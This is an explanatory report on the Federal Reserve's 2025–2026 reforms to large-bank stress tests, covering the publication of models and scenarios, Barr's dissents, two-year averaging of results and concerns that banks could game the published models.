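On 24 October 2025, the Federal Reserve's board voted 6–1 to go ahead with its proposal. The Fed would disclose the model documentation and scenarios every year and seek comment on any material change to the models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Fed advances proposal to add transparency to large bank stress tests* (2025). Barr, who cast the only vote against, objected in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) that the board had published the details before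 asking whether publication was a good idea, and that it could not take them back.

He also criticised the board's changes to the models themselves. By his account, the new models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion of capital. The board expected changes to another model, which projects banks' income before loan losses, to offset most of this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last. The $115 billion is an estimate of the effect of more lenient models, not of gaming. Barr complained that the board acknowledged in its proposal that gaming would increase but did not try to quantify its effect on capital.

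In February 2026, the board kept the existing buffers in place until 2027 while it considered the changes. Barr (2026) dissented again, arguing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that this froze the buffers at outdated levels. The results of that year's test came out in June, and Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the largest banks' capital had fallen by less than in any test since the 2020 reform.

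On 30 September 2026, the board adopted the final rules, again by 6–1. Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Federal Reserve will seek public input on its scenarios and models every year and average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028 so that it will include only results from models the public has had a chance to comment on, according to 鲍's Chinese news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

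The Federal Reserve expects the reform to make capital requirements about 50 per cent less volatile from year to year without materially changing their overall level. The averaging alone would halve the typical yearly change if results in different years were independent, because a bank's average changes each year by half the difference between the newest result and the one that drops out.

Banks with large trading operations will also face two sets of market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count. This makes gaming the test somewhat harder, since a hedge against one shock helps little if the other causes a larger loss. Barr, who cast the only vote against the reform, warned that it would significantly weaken the test and the banks' resilience.

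The good results of June 2026 don't show whether banks have started to game the published models. Barr had described the proposed scenario for that year as mild by past standards, and with the buffers frozen, banks had little to gain from a better result. Stronger evidence of gaming would be a shift into assets that look safer under the published models than in the banks' own estimates, especially among banks whose buffers depend most on the test.
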